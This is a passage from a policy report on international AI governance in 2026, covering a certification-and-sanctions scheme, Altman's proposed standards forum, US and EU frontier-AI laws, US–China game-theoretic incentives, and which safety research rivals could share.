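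3. Each state licenses the training and release of models above a certain size, the companies that train them, and large data centres. A data centre may not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer.
4. The organisation checks whether each state has put the standards into law and can enforce them. If so, it certifies the state.
5. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to export AI chips and models to those states.
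6. After some time, a state has to write these trade restrictions into its own law in order to keep its certificate.

The organisation certifies countries and leaves each country's regulator to inspect companies, partly to protect secrets. Trager and colleagues note that some countries are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to learn about nuclear technology. Certifying countries should also make governments care about their worst developer, because one careless company could make every company in the country lose its export markets. This is less fair to a careful company in a country with a poor regulator, which would lose its markets too.

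Step 6 deals with an old weakness of international agreements. A state that punishes a rule-breaker loses some trade, so each state would prefer to leave the punishment to others. Under this scheme, a state that doesn't punish rule-breakers loses its own certificate, so enforcement happens by default and states would have to act together to stop it.

The same step makes the scheme fragile, as Trager and colleagues admit. Suppose a country's AI companies make $10 billion a year in profit from exports and that meeting the standards would cost $2 billion. If certified states provide half of those profits, the country should join. But if the largest of them, which provides 35% of the profits, leaves the scheme, exclusion would cost only $1.5 billion and the country should leave too. Its departure makes the certificate less valuable to everyone who remains. The scheme therefore depends on a few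 large markets, of which the United States is the most obvious.

Aviation, shipping and banking have similar arrangements, which is the best reason to think this one is practical. But software is harder to turn away than an aircraft, and customs officers would struggle to tell which AI had helped to design a car. The scheme also leaves out military AI, so a government could keep its most dangerous project outside the rules and still hold a certificate.

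### Altman's offer of access

Sam Altman's forum would rely more on a reward, access to AI. In a Financial Times article of 1 July 2026, he proposed that it set standards, assess risks and make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). It would also protect developers from the commercial pressure to race. He compared the forum to the bodies that govern aviation safety and international finance, and to the IAEA, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported while building up their arsenals.

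Altman had already raised the idea at a lunch with G7 leaders in June. According to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said afterwards that common standards could help countries keep their access to frontier models. The leaders had reason to listen, because five days earlier the US government had told Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its newest models.

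Access is a good reward only if outsiders can't get something similar elsewhere. A country excluded from Altman's forum could wait about three months and download an open-weight model of the same general ability. For a model with comparable cybersecurity ability, the wait would be six or seven months, which is a long time to defend hospitals and banks with tools that may be weaker than the attackers'. The offer is most attractive to countries worried about cyberattacks, and it would become much less attractive if open-weight developers caught up.

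Altman didn't settle how the forum would enforce its standards. Outsiders rarely see inside the data centres where developers train models, whereas inspectors can examine an aircraft. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that governments should accept the companies' proposal only with changes, including enforceable results and a role for governments and civil society in writing the standards.

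OpenAI has changed its account of which countries would belong to the proposed body. In May, as Trump arrived in China for talks with Xi Jinping, Lehane told reporters that the company would support an American-led body with China as a member, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*. After the G7 lunch in June, he spoke of a forum for democratic countries. A forum without China could still help American developers and their customers, but it would leave out those developers' closest foreign competitors.

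### What the law required in December 2026

None of the main American measures makes a developer pass a test before selling a model.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | Nobody, though developers of models with advanced cyber abilities can volunteer | Nothing under the order |
| FRONTIER Act (still a bill) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for bigger companies | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
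| California's Senate Bill 53 | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and possibly the model's withdrawal |

Under the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then offer those models for the order's 30-day early access. The order explicitly rules out using this framework as a basis for compulsory licensing.

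Competition shaped the terms of Trump's executive order on AI. He withdrew an earlier version amid concern that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days of access and that some people in the industry wanted 14. Ninety days would have used up almost all of the lead that closed models had over Kimi K3.1 Pro in December.

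OpenAI still took part in a government review when it didn't have to. In September the government was reviewing Astra, the first model that OpenAI had placed at its "critical" level for cyber abilities, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Altman called the review a "productive process". Refusing carried no formal penalty, but the government had suspended foreign access to Anthropic's models three months earlier, so any developer could see that officials had other ways to delay a release.

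The FRONTIER Act would replace some of that improvisation. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one, which the secretary could renew only after a fresh finding. Federal officials could not restrict a model on those grounds in any other way. The bill has three tiers of duties, which *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets out:

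| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and obey a safety framework, with a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Keep a licensed outside evaluator with access to unredacted records at any time |

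The definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) cover any company "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", so they would include a Chinese developer that offered a large enough model to Americans. Collecting a fine from that developer would be harder if it had no office or bank account in the United States. An emergency order against a model whose weights were already public would also not stop people from using their own copies.

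A company that does have American assets could expect to lose money by defying an emergency order. Officials would easily notice that a banned model was still on sale, and a fine of $10 million a day would exceed the $5 million a day that each of A's models earned in the earlier example.

Outsiders' models may also fall below the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations as training methods improve, and the new official in charge could raise that threshold but not lower it. If last year's best model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a follower that learned to match it with a tenth of the computing power would need only 5 × 10²⁵. The bill would not cover the follower's model, although it could do just as much harm.

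*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. If the bill passes, it would displace the closely related laws in California, New York and Illinois and bar states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic AI risks.

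California's law is mild, so a developer has little reason to leave the Californian market over it. The law requires disclosure and incident reports but not approval before a release, an approach that Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company could find a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on sale and have no duty to reduce it. The law's revenue threshold also exempts small developers, which Built In's *Will California’s New AI Law Lead to National Standards — or Chaos?* sees as a loophole because small companies increasingly have access to large amounts of computing power.

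The EU AI Act comes closest to a market access condition, because even Chinese developers must follow it to sell in the EU. The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a dangerous model and fine it for refusing. But companies can comply in different ways, so the Act doesn't yet set a common test.

Separate laws also make compliance more expensive than one shared rule would. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California and the EU vary the deadline by severity, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A foreign developer with few American or European customers may decide that those markets aren't worth several sets of paperwork.

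### The United States and China

Market access conditions work worst between the United States and China, because Chinese developers have a huge market at home and American developers don't depend on sales in China. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) also describes China's ambition to build its own institutions for governing AI. If each country certified its friends, excluding a developer from one group could push it into the other.

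Concern about relative gains is also stronger when two rivals dominate. Neither country has another rival in AI that matters nearly as much, so Snidal's argument about the number of rivals offers little reassurance. Each could also use its gains against the other in cyberattacks or weapons, which is the reason Powell gives for why states refuse deals. Each would also have to trust inspections even though inspectors might learn secrets with military value.

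Trump and the Global Times both judged Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 by how it would affect the race between the United States and China. Amodei's plan gives China some reason for suspicion, because Beijing would be agreeing to safety rules that helped keep it behind the United States. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which limit China's access to advanced chips. Those controls would let American developers slow down without losing as much of their lead. If they paused for three months, an average lead of seven months would fall to four, unless a chip shortage held Chinese developers back by about as much.

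The case for an agreement is that an accident could hurt both countries. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, criticises Amodei for relying on a coalition of democracies, since a biological weapon or an out-of-control AI system wouldn't stop at the coalition's borders. Ryan adds that verification has to reach the places where the risks are, and a closed group can't do that.

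Suppose AI is worth 10 to the United States and 7 to China if nothing goes wrong, and a serious accident would cost each of them half of that. A testing agreement would prevent the accident but slow the leader more, leaving the United States with 9.5 and China with 8. Grieco's formula then gives the chance of an accident above which the United States should sign:

| American concern about China's relative gain (k) | Sign if the chance of an accident is above |
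|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 3 | 53% |

A government that cares a lot about its position can still sign, but it has to be much more afraid of the accidents an agreement would help prevent. Washington can make American developers test their models without asking Beijing, so it needs an agreement only for accidents that start in China or that competition with China makes more likely.

The agreements between the US and China so far fit both arguments. The two governments held a meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans would keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, around a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Fear of accidents was apparently enough to motivate the hotline. But a hotline doesn't delay anyone's model,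 so it is little evidence of whether either country would accept a rule that did.

### Which safety work can rivals share?

Rivals have sometimes helped each other with safety even while building weapons to use against each other. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) draws on Jeffrey Ding's history of such transfers, *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), to explain why this was possible. Both countries clearly benefited from preventing an accidental war, and early versions of the device were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons. The devices also didn't increase the range of missiles, so the Soviet Union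 couldn't use what it gained against the United States.

AI safety methods often lack that last property. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, makes the model both safer and more useful. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) therefore suggests that the United States may do better to avoid technical cooperation with China and instead discuss incident reporting and risk management procedures. The 2026 hotline is consistent with that advice.

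RAND also concludes from the nuclear case that earlier contact between experts can be critical when governments later want to cooperate. Such contact between American and Chinese nuclear experts has become rarer. The two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing about ten years ago, but rivalry has since derailed official engagement on the subject, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear threats. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. AI researchers have more existing contact to build on, since China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety papers since 2017.

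Bucknall and colleagues compare four kinds of joint work:

| Area | Example | A risk for the countries involved | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn how a data centre protects itself | Easier to share |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | One country shapes the standard to suit its own companies | Easier to share |
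| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing cluster | A rival uses it to improve its own AI | Harder to share |
| Evaluations | Testing models together for help with cyberattacks | A rival learns how to get more out of its models | Harder to share |

These judgements rest on argument and past examples, not measurements, and Bucknall and colleagues didn't compare the benefits of the four areas. Even the easier areas carry risks. For example, a country could hide a backdoor in a jointly built verification tool and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

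Some testing methods are riskier for countries to share than others. Writing a benchmark together carries limited risk, especially if it covers something like false or biased answers. Countries can also share the software that runs tests, as Britain has done with its Inspect toolkit. Sharing elicitation methods, which get a model to show everything it can do, is more sensitive. Asking a model to "think step by step" began as a simple way to improve its answers, and developers later built the idea into their products. A country that shared its best elicitation methods might therefore help a rival improve its models. A precise test of dangerous abilities could also show a weapon-maker whether it was making progress.

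This is a problem for a common evaluation rule, because a test result means little unless everyone knows how hard the testers tried. The United States and China could agree on which dangers to test for, how many attempts to allow and how to report the results, while keeping their prompts and tools secret. Each government would then test its own developers, much as national regulators would under Trager and colleagues' scheme. But a government that wanted a reassuring result could use weak prompts, and its rival would see only that the model had passed.

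Bucknall and colleagues suggest joint research on audits whose results an outsider can verify. A government might use such an audit to prove that it ran an agreed test on the right model and reported the score correctly. It would still need a way to show that the secret prompts were good. Perhaps both countries could first try their methods on an older open-weight model whose abilities they already know.
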